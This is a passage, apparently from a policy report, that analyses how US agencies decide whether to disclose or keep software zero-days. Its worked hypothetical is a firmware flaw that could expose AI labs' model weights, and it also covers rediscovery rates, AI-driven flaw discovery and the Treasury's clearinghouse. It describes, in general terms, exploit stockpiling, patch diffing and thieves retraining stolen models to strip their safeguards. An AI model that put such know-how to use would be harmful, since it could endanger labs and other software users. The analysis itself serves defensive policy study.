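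No member represents software vendors or AI labs, although some have reasons to share the labs' concerns. The Energy Department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers and would want to keep foreign intelligence services out of their management firmware. The Commerce Department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which works with AI developers on security. Another agency can join a discussion if it shows that it is responsible for the affected systems or has an interest in the flaw.

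The NSA acts as the board's secretariat. It receives submissions, notifies the other agencies, keeps the records and drafts the annual report. The charter requires it to stay neutral in this role, and the White House official in charge can give the job to another agency if that agency's head agrees. The role gives the NSA no extra vote, and the NSA is a practical choice because it finds many of the flaws and has secure systems for handling them. But the NSA may also have more to lose from disclosure than any other agency, and it keeps the official account of each dispute.

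### The firmware flaw goes before the board

Suppose the agency's own researchers found the firmware flaw two years before the source's report. To enter the VEP, a flaw must be newly discovered, which covers any zero-day the government has found since the first charter took effect in 2010. It must also be "not publicly known", which means that the vendor is unaware of it and nobody has published it. The firmware flaw meets both conditions, and would even if a foreign service already knew about it, because secret knowledge abroad doesn't count as public.

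The agency sends the secretariat a description of the flaw, a list of affected products and a recommendation to restrict it. It must do this "as soon as is practicable", which leaves it some room to delay. The secretariat then has one business day after acknowledging the submission to notify the other agencies and ask whether they have an equity in the flaw. Agencies that have one get five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation. If, for example, Homeland Security and Energy disagree, the submitting agency's experts must hold talks with them within seven business days. If the talks fail, the participants give the ERB a set of options.

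The ERB tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. The public text omits the size of the majority needed and how the Defense Department casts its vote when the two sides of the NSA disagree. The result is preliminary for five business days and becomes final if no agency with an equity contests it in that time. If one does, the dispute goes to the NSC's committees, where more senior officials can settle it.

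If the government decides to report the flaw, the agency that submitted it tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. When agencies disagree about a flaw but none appeals the decision, the fixed periods add up to 25 business days, or five weeks. Waiting for a monthly meeting could add several weeks. The vendor then has to write a patch, and the labs have to install it.

The charter's general policy favors disclosure, but it sets no deadline for an appeal to the NSC. While an appeal continues, the agency may not tell the vendor about the flaw, whether the ERB voted for disclosure or secrecy.

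If the ERB votes to restrict the firmware flaw, it must reassess the flaw every year until the government discloses it, the public learns of it, or something else removes the risk. FCW reported that Joyce told an audience in 2017 that a decision to keep a flaw was "not a lifetime waiver" and that officials reviewed it every six months. That is twice as often as the charter requires, and nothing obliges the board to keep to that schedule.

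Two years later, the source reports that a foreign service is breaking into data centers through the same flaw. The agency must tell the secretariat immediately, and discussions must begin by the next business day. Under the charter, participants must quickly agree on disclosure or a way to reduce the harm, or take the matter to the ERB. They could still decide to keep the flaw secret, but Joyce said officials would be "highly, highly likely" to release an exploit they knew was in use elsewhere.

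This rule can conflict with protecting the source. To restart the talks, the agency has to tell people in other departments that a foreign service is using the flaw, and some of them will guess how the agency knows. It could share less, for example that another government "probably" has the flaw, but Homeland Security would then find it harder to judge how urgent the danger was. An officer who fears for the source has a reason to wait for firmer evidence, and the foreign service keeps its access to American data centers in the meantime.

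The report also removes one of the best arguments for secrecy. In a White House statement reprinted in *Document* (Sauter, 2017), Joyce called disclosing every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". He added that the government can rarely see what its adversaries have found, so the flaws it reports are unlikely to be the ones they use. That may well be true of most zero-days, but in the firmware case the agency knows that its adversary is using this flaw, so a patch would close the foreign service's route into every lab that installed it.

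### What the agencies weigh

Annex B of the charter lists four groups of questions for agencies to consider when they take a position. The table shows how the main questions apply to the firmware flaw.

| Group | Main questions | The firmware flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Where and how widely do people use the product? How likely are attackers to find the flaw? How severe would the harm be? Can users protect themselves, and would they install a patch? | Data centers everywhere run the firmware, and a foreign service already has the flaw. Isolating the management network would help. Many owners would be slow to patch. |
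| Intelligence, law enforcement and operations | How useful is the flaw, especially against important targets? Could an agency get the same results another way? Would disclosure reveal sources or methods? | The agency is using the flaw now and may have no substitute. Disclosure could endanger its source. |
| Commerce | If people learned that the government knew of the flaw, how would that affect its relations with industry? | The vendor and its customers would be angry that the agency had kept quiet for two years. |
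| International partnerships | How would the same revelation affect relations with other countries? | Allies run the same servers, and some might suspect that the agency had used the flaw on them. |

The question about sources and methods covers two dangers. The foreign service may wonder whether someone told the Americans about its operation. The agency's own targets may learn from the patch what to look for, search their old logs and find that the agency has been inside their networks for years. But a patch arouses less suspicion than a single lab blocking an obscure function, because vendors fix flaws routinely and mostly act on reports from ordinary security researchers. The source may therefore be safer after a public patch than after a private warning to one lab.

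Annex B also raises the problem that, once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the vendor changed, and attack customers who haven't updated. This matters for server firmware because installing an update can mean taking machines out of service, and a lab in the middle of a long training run may want to wait.

The charter doesn't assign weights to any of these questions. It calls for "repeatable" methods where possible and mentions prevalence, reliance and severity as factors to assess. These roughly mean how many people use the product, how much they depend on its security, and how bad an attack would be. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that anyone can assess these factors reliably. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft had trouble judging the risk of many flaws because it didn't know how many other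 companies had built its code into medical devices, banking machines and other equipment.

### Where AI labs fit in

A lab benefits most from this process when the flaw is in its own product. If an agency finds a weakness in a lab's coding assistant and the government decides to disseminate it, the agency tells the lab directly, because the lab is the vendor. That decision should be even easier when the flaw is in software that one lab uses only internally, since no foreign target runs it and no agency would gain much by keeping the flaw secret.

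Labs are in a weaker position with equipment they buy, such as servers, network switches and the software that coordinates thousands of AI chips. The agency reports a flaw in these to the vendor, and the lab learns of it when other customers do. If the product is common, labs benefit from other customers' need for a patch. The firmware flaw is an example, because hospitals and banks run the same kind of firmware. A board that had never considered AI could still decide to disclose the flaw.

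A flaw in a specialized product that only a few AI labs use is a harder case. Annex B does not single out any small group of users whose losses would be unusually large, so the labs have to rely on its questions about severity. Those questions are broad enough to help, since agencies should consider the possible consequences of an attack and what an attacker would gain. An official could answer that a foreign intelligence service would gain the weights of a frontier model.

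Whether that answer changes the decision depends on how the board combines it with the small number of users. Suppose the board scores each flaw from 1 to 5 on prevalence, reliance and severity. The scores here are invented, and the government has not published its method. A flaw in a common office printer gets 5, 3 and 2. A flaw in software that five labs use to manage their training machines gets 1, 5 and 5. Adding the scores and multiplying them both sound reasonable. Adding makes the lab flaw more urgent, by 11 to 10, while multiplying makes the printer flaw more urgent, by 30 to 25.

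A severity scale with a maximum score also doesn't show how much labs have to lose. The ratings that security teams commonly use measure how fully an attacker can take over a machine, and mostly leave out what is on it. A flaw that gives complete control of a dentist's server therefore gets the same rating as one that gives complete control of a server holding model weights.

Someone on the board also has to know that the labs use the product. Labs have good reason to keep their equipment secret, and a vendor may not know which customer stores weights on which machines. The FBI, CISA or the Commerce Department could learn this from the labs and tell the board. The NSA may already know it through its work with labs, but telling the board would give it a reason to report a flaw that the NSA's own hackers might want to keep.

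A flaw in the specialized software that American AI labs use may also have high offensive value. If foreign AI developers use the same software, US agencies can exploit the flaw to get into some of the networks they most want to read. The small number of American users can also count against disclosure, because the board may think it can quietly protect five labs while keeping the flaw.

Annex B allows the board to take a lab's potential losses seriously but doesn't require anyone to find out what they are. The answers to the severity questions reflect those losses only when the official answering is well informed.

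### What never reaches the board

Agencies may keep some flaws out of this review because of agreements with partners or sensitive operations. The charter describes the categories of these flaws in a classified annex, Annex C. An agency must keep its own list of them and report them to the ERB's chair. The other members learn only how many there are.

The partner agreements include nondisclosure agreements with companies that sell exploits. A company that wants to sell the same exploit to several governments will insist on one, because a patch would make the exploit useless. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at EFF, told Dark Reading (2017) that these exceptions were a problem because such agreements were reportedly very common. Foreign governments can impose similar conditions. If an ally had told the agency about the firmware flaw on condition that it kept the flaw secret, the ERB might never discuss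 it.

An exception could matter again once the foreign service starts using the flaw. The charter's rule about restarting talks by the next business day applies to a flaw that is "subject to a prior and ongoing decision to restrict", and the ERB can't have made that decision about a flaw it never considered. Read literally, the rule would not require an agency to tell the secretariat if it learned that spies were using such a flaw against American companies. Annex C may contain a separate rule for this, but the public can't check.

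An agency can also avoid review if it knows too little about a flaw, as the FBI did in 2016. After an attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people in December 2015, the FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. It obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help, but Apple refused. In March 2016 the FBI dropped the case because an outside company had found a way in. In April it said it could not submit the method to the VEP because it had bought the use of the tool without the rights to technical details about the flaw.

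The Washington Post later identified the company as Azimuth Security, an Australian firm, and reported that its method relied partly on a flaw in code from Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed the flaw within a few months, apparently without knowing about the FBI's use of it, so Apple's customers were protected by luck. The 2017 charter doesn't clearly prevent the same thing from happening again, because an agency must describe a flaw to submit it, and an agency that buys a tool without the technical details may be unable to. A government could close this gap by refusing to buy exploits without those details, but it would pay more and some sellers would go elsewhere.

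The VEP also excludes some flaws because there is little to decide about them. Security researchers and incident responders don't need the board's approval for flaws they find and intend to disclose quickly, which is sensible because review would only delay the patch. This exclusion probably also covers much of what labs and other companies submit for repair to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which the Treasury set up in consultation with the NSA and others, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The VEP charter directs agencies to "appropriately safeguard" information about flaws that other people have found, but it doesn't expressly forbid using a flaw before the patch arrives.

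The charter also excludes badly configured devices, the misuse of ordinary features, and products designed without any security. A foreign service that steals an administrator's password and uses the management firmware to reinstall a lab's servers has not exploited a flaw as the VEP defines it. If an agency learns of this technique, the ERB does not vote on whether to disclose it, and whether the lab gets a warning depends entirely on the rules for sharing threat intelligence.

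The exemption for warnings, by contrast, can help labs. The charter is not meant to stop agencies from immediately protecting their own networks or warning "entities actively threatened by a malicious cyber event". A lab with an intruder in its network clearly qualifies, because the charter gives ongoing unauthorized access as an example. A lab that the source has named as the next target probably qualifies too, but one that only runs the same firmware as earlier victims would have a weak claim. Where the exemption applies and the rules on classified information allow it, an FBI agent can call the lab the same day instead of waiting five weeks for the ERB.

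### The public record

For years the government offered only percentages. Joyce said in 2017 that it disclosed about 90% of the flaws it obtained. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say when. An agency can use a flaw for years, report it once it is less useful, and still count it as disclosed. A percentage also gives every flaw the same weight, and the few that an agency keeps are likely to be among the most powerful.

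The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a document of a few sentences, gives the first real numbers. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public through the VEP. It disclosed 29 after their first submission and 10 after reconsidering flaws from earlier years. The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws the government kept.

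The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with these numbers. If 29 flaws were 90% of the year's new submissions, the board reviewed about 32 and restricted only three. But it also released 10 older flaws that year, more than it would restrict in three years at that rate. Perhaps 2023 was unusual and the board was clearing out an old collection. Or perhaps it restricts more than three flaws in a normal year, and the 90% includes those it releases later. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out every flaw that never went before the board.

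Moussouris suggested to Zero Day that in each earlier review of those 10 flaws, the ERB must have found that the risk had not increased enough to stop using them. An agency might also have lost interest in a flaw after its targets replaced the product, leaving it no reason to object to the flaw's release. It would matter much more to labs if the board released some of the 10 because foreign hackers had also found them, but ODNI gave no reasons for the releases.

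Congress also asked how many of the disclosed flaws vendors had patched. ODNI answered that the number was unknown because intelligence agencies don't collect it. That is odd, because under the charter, the agency that reports a flaw is supposed to follow up with the vendor so that the ERB can judge whether the vendor has done enough. Either agencies aren't following up, or they follow up case by case and nobody adds up the results.

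Joyce had promised in 2017 that the government would publish yearly figures. A 2019 law required ODNI to report them to Congress, and a 2022 amendment required it to publish the unclassified part. By early 2025 only the appendix for 2023 was public, and it came out through Senator Ron Wyden's office. The intelligence committees receive more, including the number of flaws submitted and the number that agencies exclude. But an aide to Wyden told Zero Day that the public could not see how often agencies with offensive missions outvoted those with defensive ones, or how often an appeal decided the outcome.

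The best-known case of disclosure is CVE-2020-0601, a flaw the NSA found in the part of Windows that checks digital certificates. Computers use these certificates to confirm that a program or website is what it claims to be. An attacker could forge one to make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted company. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw and, for the first time, let the company publicly credit it with such a find. Microsoft released a patch on January 14, 2020, and CISA gave civilian agencies ten business days to install it. Independent researchers published working attacks within about two days of the patch.

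The NSA gave up a flaw that would have been valuable for spying, but this decision was easier than the one about the firmware flaw. Windows runs on an enormous number of American computers, including the military's, and Microsoft had seen no sign that anyone was using the flaw. The NSA also publicized this case when it was trying to persuade companies to trust its new Cybersecurity Directorate, so the case is a poor guide to how the agency handles flaws that expose few Americans.

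### The British process

Britain published its own process in November 2018. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, runs it, and it also starts from a preference for disclosure. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first, and a board that includes other government departments decides any cases the panel can't agree on. Officials weigh how easily someone could fix the flaw, how much the agencies need it, and how much danger it poses to British users. They review each decision to keep a flaw at least once a year.

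The British give their defenders more formal power. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which protects British networks, chairs the committee that oversees the process and can send exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and the Foreign Secretary. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who supervises the use of surveillance powers, also reviews the process, whereas the VEP has no outside reviewer apart from Congress. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so its head reports to the same director as GCHQ's hackers. The British process also exempts some flaws that allies have already reviewed and then shared. If the United States restricts the firmware flaw and tells GCHQ about it, the NCSC may never get to argue that British labs need the patch.

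## What does keeping a flaw cost, and how has AI changed the cost?

The American and British boards both have to weigh the danger of keeping a flaw, but neither has published a way of calculating it. A simple rule shows what the calculation would need. The government should keep a flaw only if

V > p × q × L

V is the flaw's operational value, roughly the worth of the intelligence it brings in. The chance that an adversary finds or steals the flaw is p, and q is the chance that the adversary then uses it against the people the government wants to protect. L is the loss if that happens. All four have to cover the same period, and V and L have to be in the same unit, such as dollars.

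Suppose the agency in the firmware case has no report yet that anyone else knows about the flaw. It values the flaw at $40 million a year. It thinks an adversary who had the flaw would be 30% likely (q) to use it against an American lab, causing a $1 billion loss (L). (These numbers are invented.) Multiplying q by L gives $300 million, so the agency should keep the flaw if p, the chance that an adversary has it, is below about 13% a year and report it if p is higher. Once the source reports that a foreign service is using the flaw, p is 1, and the agency should keep the flaw only if it values it at more than $300 million.

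This rule simplifies the real decision. It assumes that reporting a flaw removes the danger, but many customers patch late or never. It also compares gains and losses that fall on different people, since the agency gets the intelligence and the lab loses the weights. Officials whose job is to produce intelligence will see the value of that intelligence (V) much more easily than the lab's loss (L).

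### Why stolen weights make the loss so large

A lab can't cancel stolen model weights the way a bank can cancel stolen card numbers. It could undo the theft only by finding and deleting every copy the thief has made, and it may not know about the theft, because its own files are still there. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the lab can't monitor the thief's use or cut off access, as it could with a customer.

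The harm can spread well beyond the lab. Some frontier models are now very good at finding software flaws, so a foreign service that stole such a model could use it to search everyone's software for zero-days. The service might well find some that US agencies are keeping, so a single theft could raise p for every other flaw an agency holds.

L is limited because the thief needs suitable chips and skilled engineers, and because models go out of date quickly. Semafor puts the best open-source models less than a year behind the frontier. If that is right, a thief gains less than a year's lead over what anyone can download. A foreign service could still do a great deal of damage in that time, especially if the victims had not yet used a similar model to check their own software. Any figure for L is mostly guesswork, and the $1 billion in the example could be several times too low or too high.

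### How often did other people find the same flaw?

Rediscovery occurs when someone else independently finds a flaw that the government already holds. Two studies from 2017 give the best public estimates of rediscovery before AI. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined 207 exploits that a private group of researchers had collected between 2002 and 2016. They called the group BUSBY to conceal its identity. Some of BUSBY's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its collection was a reasonable stand-in for an intelligence agency's. However, the collection was incomplete because 20 to 30 exploits had been removed as too sensitive to share.

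Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws had become public, and when. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the group found the flaw, although a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half. To measure rediscovery, they calculated what share of a stockpile outsiders would have found and disclosed by the time its owner next checked it. The median was 0.87% for an owner who checked every 90 days and 5.76% for one who checked every year. Over the whole 14 years, it was 40%. They found no type of flaw that clearly lasted longer than others, so an agency couldn't reduce the danger much by choosing which flaws to keep, though a larger collection might have revealed a difference.

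Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery in the records of four widely used programs. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported.

| Program | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate report | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
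| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone software) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures from October 2017. The original version, published that July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%, according to Naked Security. Herr and colleagues then learned that Google's testing software had generated some of the Chrome duplicates automatically, and that others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew their July suggestion that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They accepted that too little was known about the flaws the government kept to support an estimate.

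The two teams got different results partly because they studied different kinds of flaws. BUSBY wanted flaws it could turn into working exploits and keep private. Ablon and Bogart suggested that people with that aim look in different places and use different techniques than people who hunt for bugs to report. Chrome and Android, by contrast, attract many researchers hoping for a reward from Google, and those researchers are more likely to find the same bug.

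The measurements also differed. Herr and colleagues could count a duplicate only if it arrived before the patch, because few people report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. Attackers who had found a flaw wouldn't have reported it. Herr and colleagues' rates are therefore probably too low for the programs they studied. Ablon and Bogart could follow a flaw for years, but they could tell that someone else had found it only when it became public.

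Neither study shows how often a foreign intelligence service secretly finds a flaw that an American agency is keeping, and p depends mostly on that rate. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this criticism of the RAND study. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's collection with an adversary's but couldn't get one. They used public discoveries instead and admitted that this relied on a weak assumption.

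The disagreement is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. If exploits expired at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% expired each year, and the finding that a quarter expired within a year and a half would imply about 17%. Both fall within the range that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome, Firefox and Android. The 5.76% may be lower because it is the median of periods that varied widely, while the estimate of average life comes from 127 exploits with better records. An official who quotes only the 5.76% is choosing the RAND figure most favorable to keeping exploits.

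Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, which sells exploits, gave even shorter lifetimes in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, with an average of about one year and a maximum of three. His company has an interest in short estimates because it sells replacements. But the RAND data partly support him, since the exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

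Small differences in the yearly rate of rediscovery add up when an agency keeps a flaw for a long time. If the chance of rediscovery is r each year, the chance over three years is 1 − (1 − r)³. The table applies this formula to the invented example, in which the flaw is worth $120 million over three years. The 60% rate is a hypothetical case in which AI makes rediscovery much more common.

| Yearly rediscovery | Chance over three years | Expected loss (p × q × L) | Decision |
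|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 16% | $48 million | Keep |
| 20% | 49% | $146 million | Report |
| 60% | 94% | $281 million | Report |

The formula treats every year alike, which probably overstates the danger of an old flaw. In both the Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of duplicate reports came within a month of the original. A flaw that no one else finds in its first year may be hard to find. But Herr thought the rates he had found were high enough to justify changing policy, and told CyberScoop that the government should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more aggressively.

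### When someone steals the flaw

An adversary can also learn of a flaw from a stolen exploit. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had spent more than five years using an exploit called EternalBlue, which targeted a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network. The Shadow Brokers, the group that had been publishing stolen NSA tools, released it on April 14, 2017. On May 12, ransomware called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. WannaCry disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack that US officials estimated had cost more than $10 billion.

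Microsoft released a patch on March 14, a month before the leak and 59 days before WannaCry, reportedly because the NSA had warned it after learning of the theft. Customers who had installed the patch were protected from the worm, which is the usual defense of the NSA and a good argument against blaming it for every infection. But keeping the flaw still left customers with two months to update their machines, instead of the five years they could have had. The NSA apparently warned Microsoft only after losing control of the exploit, and the thieves could have used it quietly until then.

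Herr and colleagues used the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA exploits as a rough check on their own figures. Of five serious flaws in the leak, only one had already turned up in attacks and been patched. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they advised skepticism because nobody outside the government knows how much of the NSA's stock the Shadow Brokers had.

Thefts have continued. In October 2025, Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defense contractor that makes hacking tools, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. He had sold a Russian broker at least eight stolen exploit components meant for the US and allied governments.

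For a single flaw, theft adds a little to p. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 5.7% and the chance of theft is 3%, p is about 8.5%. But one thief can take a whole collection, as the Shadow Brokers case showed. A board that reviews flaws one at a time could accept a small risk on each and never consider the harm from losing them all at once.

### What AI has found

AI weakens the best reason for keeping an old flaw. If human researchers had missed a flaw for ten years, an agency could reasonably assume it was hard to find. A model that reads far more code than any person can may find it quickly, and those ten years are weak evidence of how long the model will take.

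The largest public test is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. It gives selected companies and open-source developers access to a model called Mythos Preview so they can find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also ran its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 findings. The model estimated that 6,202 of these were of high or critical severity.

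Human reviewers then checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms did most of this work, and Anthropic did a small part. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and confirmed that 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated. If the unchecked findings hold up at the same rate, Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 serious flaws from this scan alone. Herr and colleagues had found 2,679 in nine years of records, though from only four programs. The projection could be too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing findings.

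In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026), who also worked on the Harvard study, was suspicious of the data. He wrote that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right about that, an agency with a secret stock of flaws has even more to worry about, because people outside Anthropic's program can find the same flaws with models they already have.

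Repairs have been much slower than discovery. Five months into the project, only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, less than 1% of the original 23,019. Anthropic blamed the delay on the time people need to check each finding before passing it on.

The scan's results don't show how many of the flaws an intelligence agency already knew about. The scan also covered only open-source projects, while much of the equipment in a data center runs proprietary code that outsiders can't easily read. Vendors can scan that code themselves, and some of Anthropic's partners are large hardware and software companies. In the firmware case, the agency would want to know whether the vendor had started scanning, because the flaw the agency is keeping might then stay usable for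 only months.

### What attackers have exploited

So far, attackers have not exploited most of these discoveries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), but Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. Still, attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

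The number of zero-days that attackers used rose by more than a third, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, although ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) called the increase marginal. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 132, well above Google's counts of 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, as reported in TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*.

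Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible reasons why zero-day attacks hadn't risen further. AI may not yet be good enough to find many important new flaws, or governments and exploit brokers may be finding them and using them undetected. He thought undetected use was less likely because so many defenders are searching with AI too. The Glasswing results suggest a third explanation, that the best models can find such flaws but few attackers have had access to them. A foreign service would gain that access if it stole the models' weights.

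At least one attacker may already have used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first such case the company had identified. Google believes that the attacker planned to use the exploit widely and that it may have prevented this by discovering the flaw.

Google's researchers attributed most of the growth in exploitation to n-days, flaws that are already public when attackers use them. They suggested attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and build exploits from them. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software, which technicians use to control machines from a distance. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were within a week. A lab that ran the software and took ten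 days to patch it would have been safer if the agent had never found the flaw.

Labs also have to worry about flaws in the software that runs their models. Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software over the 20 months, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Some were in programs that serve models to users, and Help Net Security reports that such flaws can let an attacker extract model checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Google had confirmed attacks on only a handful of the 2,076. But with so many people searching the software that handles weights, an agency that keeps a flaw in it should assume a much higher p than the 2017 studies suggest.

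### Does bulk discovery favor reporting flaws or keeping them?

One view is that AI makes hoarding flaws pointless. If defenders find a flaw first, the vendor patches it and the agency loses its access anyway, so V falls. If an adversary finds it first, the expected loss rises. Either way, the agency gains less by keeping the flaw than it did in 2017.

AI may also help agencies find new flaws, which would make losing old ones matter less. That is a better argument for reporting flaws than for keeping them, because an agency that can easily replace a flaw gives up very little by reporting it. Suppose a replacement for the firmware flaw costs $2 million and takes 22 days, the median time BUSBY needed to turn a flaw into a working exploit. The agency would lose about $2.4 million worth of intelligence while it waited. Keeping the old flaw would then be worth about $4.4 million a year instead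 of $40 million, while the expected loss would be about $17 million even at the lowest RAND rate, so the agency should report it.

Ablon and Bogart described a stronger argument for keeping the flaw before AI discovery became widespread. If software contains so many flaws that another can always be found, patching one protects customers very little, because the foreign service will just use a different one. Suppose the service would find another way into the lab three times out of four. Reporting the firmware flaw would then prevent only a quarter of the expected loss, or about $4.3 million, and the two sides of the rule would be nearly equal again.

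The answer depends partly on whether defenders can reduce the total number of flaws. If they can find and fix flaws faster than programmers create them, each patch leaves attackers with fewer alternatives. The Glasswing figures are discouraging because defenders had found thousands of flaws but fixed only a few hundred.

Even a quick patch may not work. In May 2025, a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a contest whose organizers pass the flaws to vendors. Microsoft released patches on July 8, but attackers found ways around them and broke into hundreds of organizations that month, before Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw. An agency that had kept the same flaw could have pointed out that reporting it would not have saved those victims. But the agency would have had little control over when the flaw became known, because someone else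 could find and demonstrate it, as the researcher did.

Slow patching is a weaker objection to disclosure when the main concern is AI labs. Hospitals may run an unpatched server for years because they have few technicians and old equipment. A frontier lab has the money and staff to install an urgent patch within days, and to isolate the system in the meantime, if someone tells it the flaw matters. If L consists mostly of a few labs' weights, disclosure can prevent much of the loss even when most of the product's other customers don't patch.

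The case for reporting is therefore strongest for flaws in common products that labs use and that AI can easily search. Agencies could reasonably keep more of the flaws they find in obscure foreign products, because few American companies run those products and the agency might struggle to find a replacement flaw.

### Labs as targets, finders and suppliers

An AI lab used to be just another customer waiting for vendors to patch their software. It is still a target, but it may now also know about thousands of flaws that the vendors don't, and its models can help agencies break into networks.

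The NSA is reportedly doing this already. Semafor relayed a report that the agency was using Mythos for hacking while the government was fighting Anthropic in court. The report is second-hand, but it fits the NSA's public statement that it wants access to all AI models.

If the NSA and the defenders use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about fuzzers, older tools that feed a program junk data until it crashes. They counted it as rediscovery when two parties found a flaw with the same tool, and noted that attackers are more likely to use a widely available tool. An agency that finds a flaw with Mythos should therefore expect Anthropic's partners to find it too, perhaps soon. The agency would do better to keep flaws it found in other ways.

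When a lab reports a flaw to a vendor, it may unknowingly end an intelligence agency's operation. The agency can't ask the lab to leave that flaw alone without revealing that it knows about the flaw, and probably that it is using it. It could ask the lab to delay a large batch of reports, but that would leave the lab's other customers exposed to all the flaws in the batch.

A lab's list of unfixed flaws is also worth stealing. After five months, more than 90% of the Glasswing findings had not reached the people who could fix them. A foreign service that copied the list would still have to work out which findings were real and write exploits for them, but it would start with thousands of leads. Some might be flaws that American agencies were using or that were present in American military systems. Even an agency concerned only with its own operations therefore has a reason to help protect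 the lab.

Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that testing with Mythos had found such flaws. When the affected program exists only inside the government, officials can fix it without giving up anything. The choice is harder if a classified network runs a commercial product, because an agency may be exploiting the same flaw abroad. The agency could protect the classified network with a mitigation and keep the flaw secret, but labs that use the product would not get the mitigation.

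### The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

President Trump ordered the creation of Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse, on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it with willing AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep participants' searches for flaws from interfering with one another, check that the flaws are real, and decide which ones need patches first. If it works, it could relieve the bottleneck that has held up Glasswing.

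The Treasury had to consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The order doesn't specify whether NSA staff may read the reports companies submit. It also doesn't mention the VEP or forbid agencies from using a reported flaw before the vendor has fixed it. Since the VEP charter doesn't expressly forbid this either, an agency with access to the reports could probably exploit a flaw that a lab had reported in good faith. There is no public evidence that any agency has done so.

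The NSA may have little need to take flaws from the clearinghouse, because it has skilled researchers and can use some of the same models, so it can find many of these flaws itself. Companies report voluntarily and could stop if they learned that the NSA was taking flaws from the clearinghouse. The NSA would then lose early notice of flaws in American systems, including its own.

If an agency saw that a company had reported a flaw the agency was already using, it could rush to collect what it wanted before the patch came out. It might also argue that other flaws deserved attention first. Because the clearinghouse sets priorities for both searching and patching, someone who knew which flaws the agency was keeping could influence how long those flaws stayed usable, and the public would have no way of noticing.

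China has a reporting system that feeds intelligence work. Since September 2021, its rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese government hackers' greater use of zero-days. The American clearinghouse is voluntary and run by the Treasury, but a lab could reasonably ask how else it differs from China's system.

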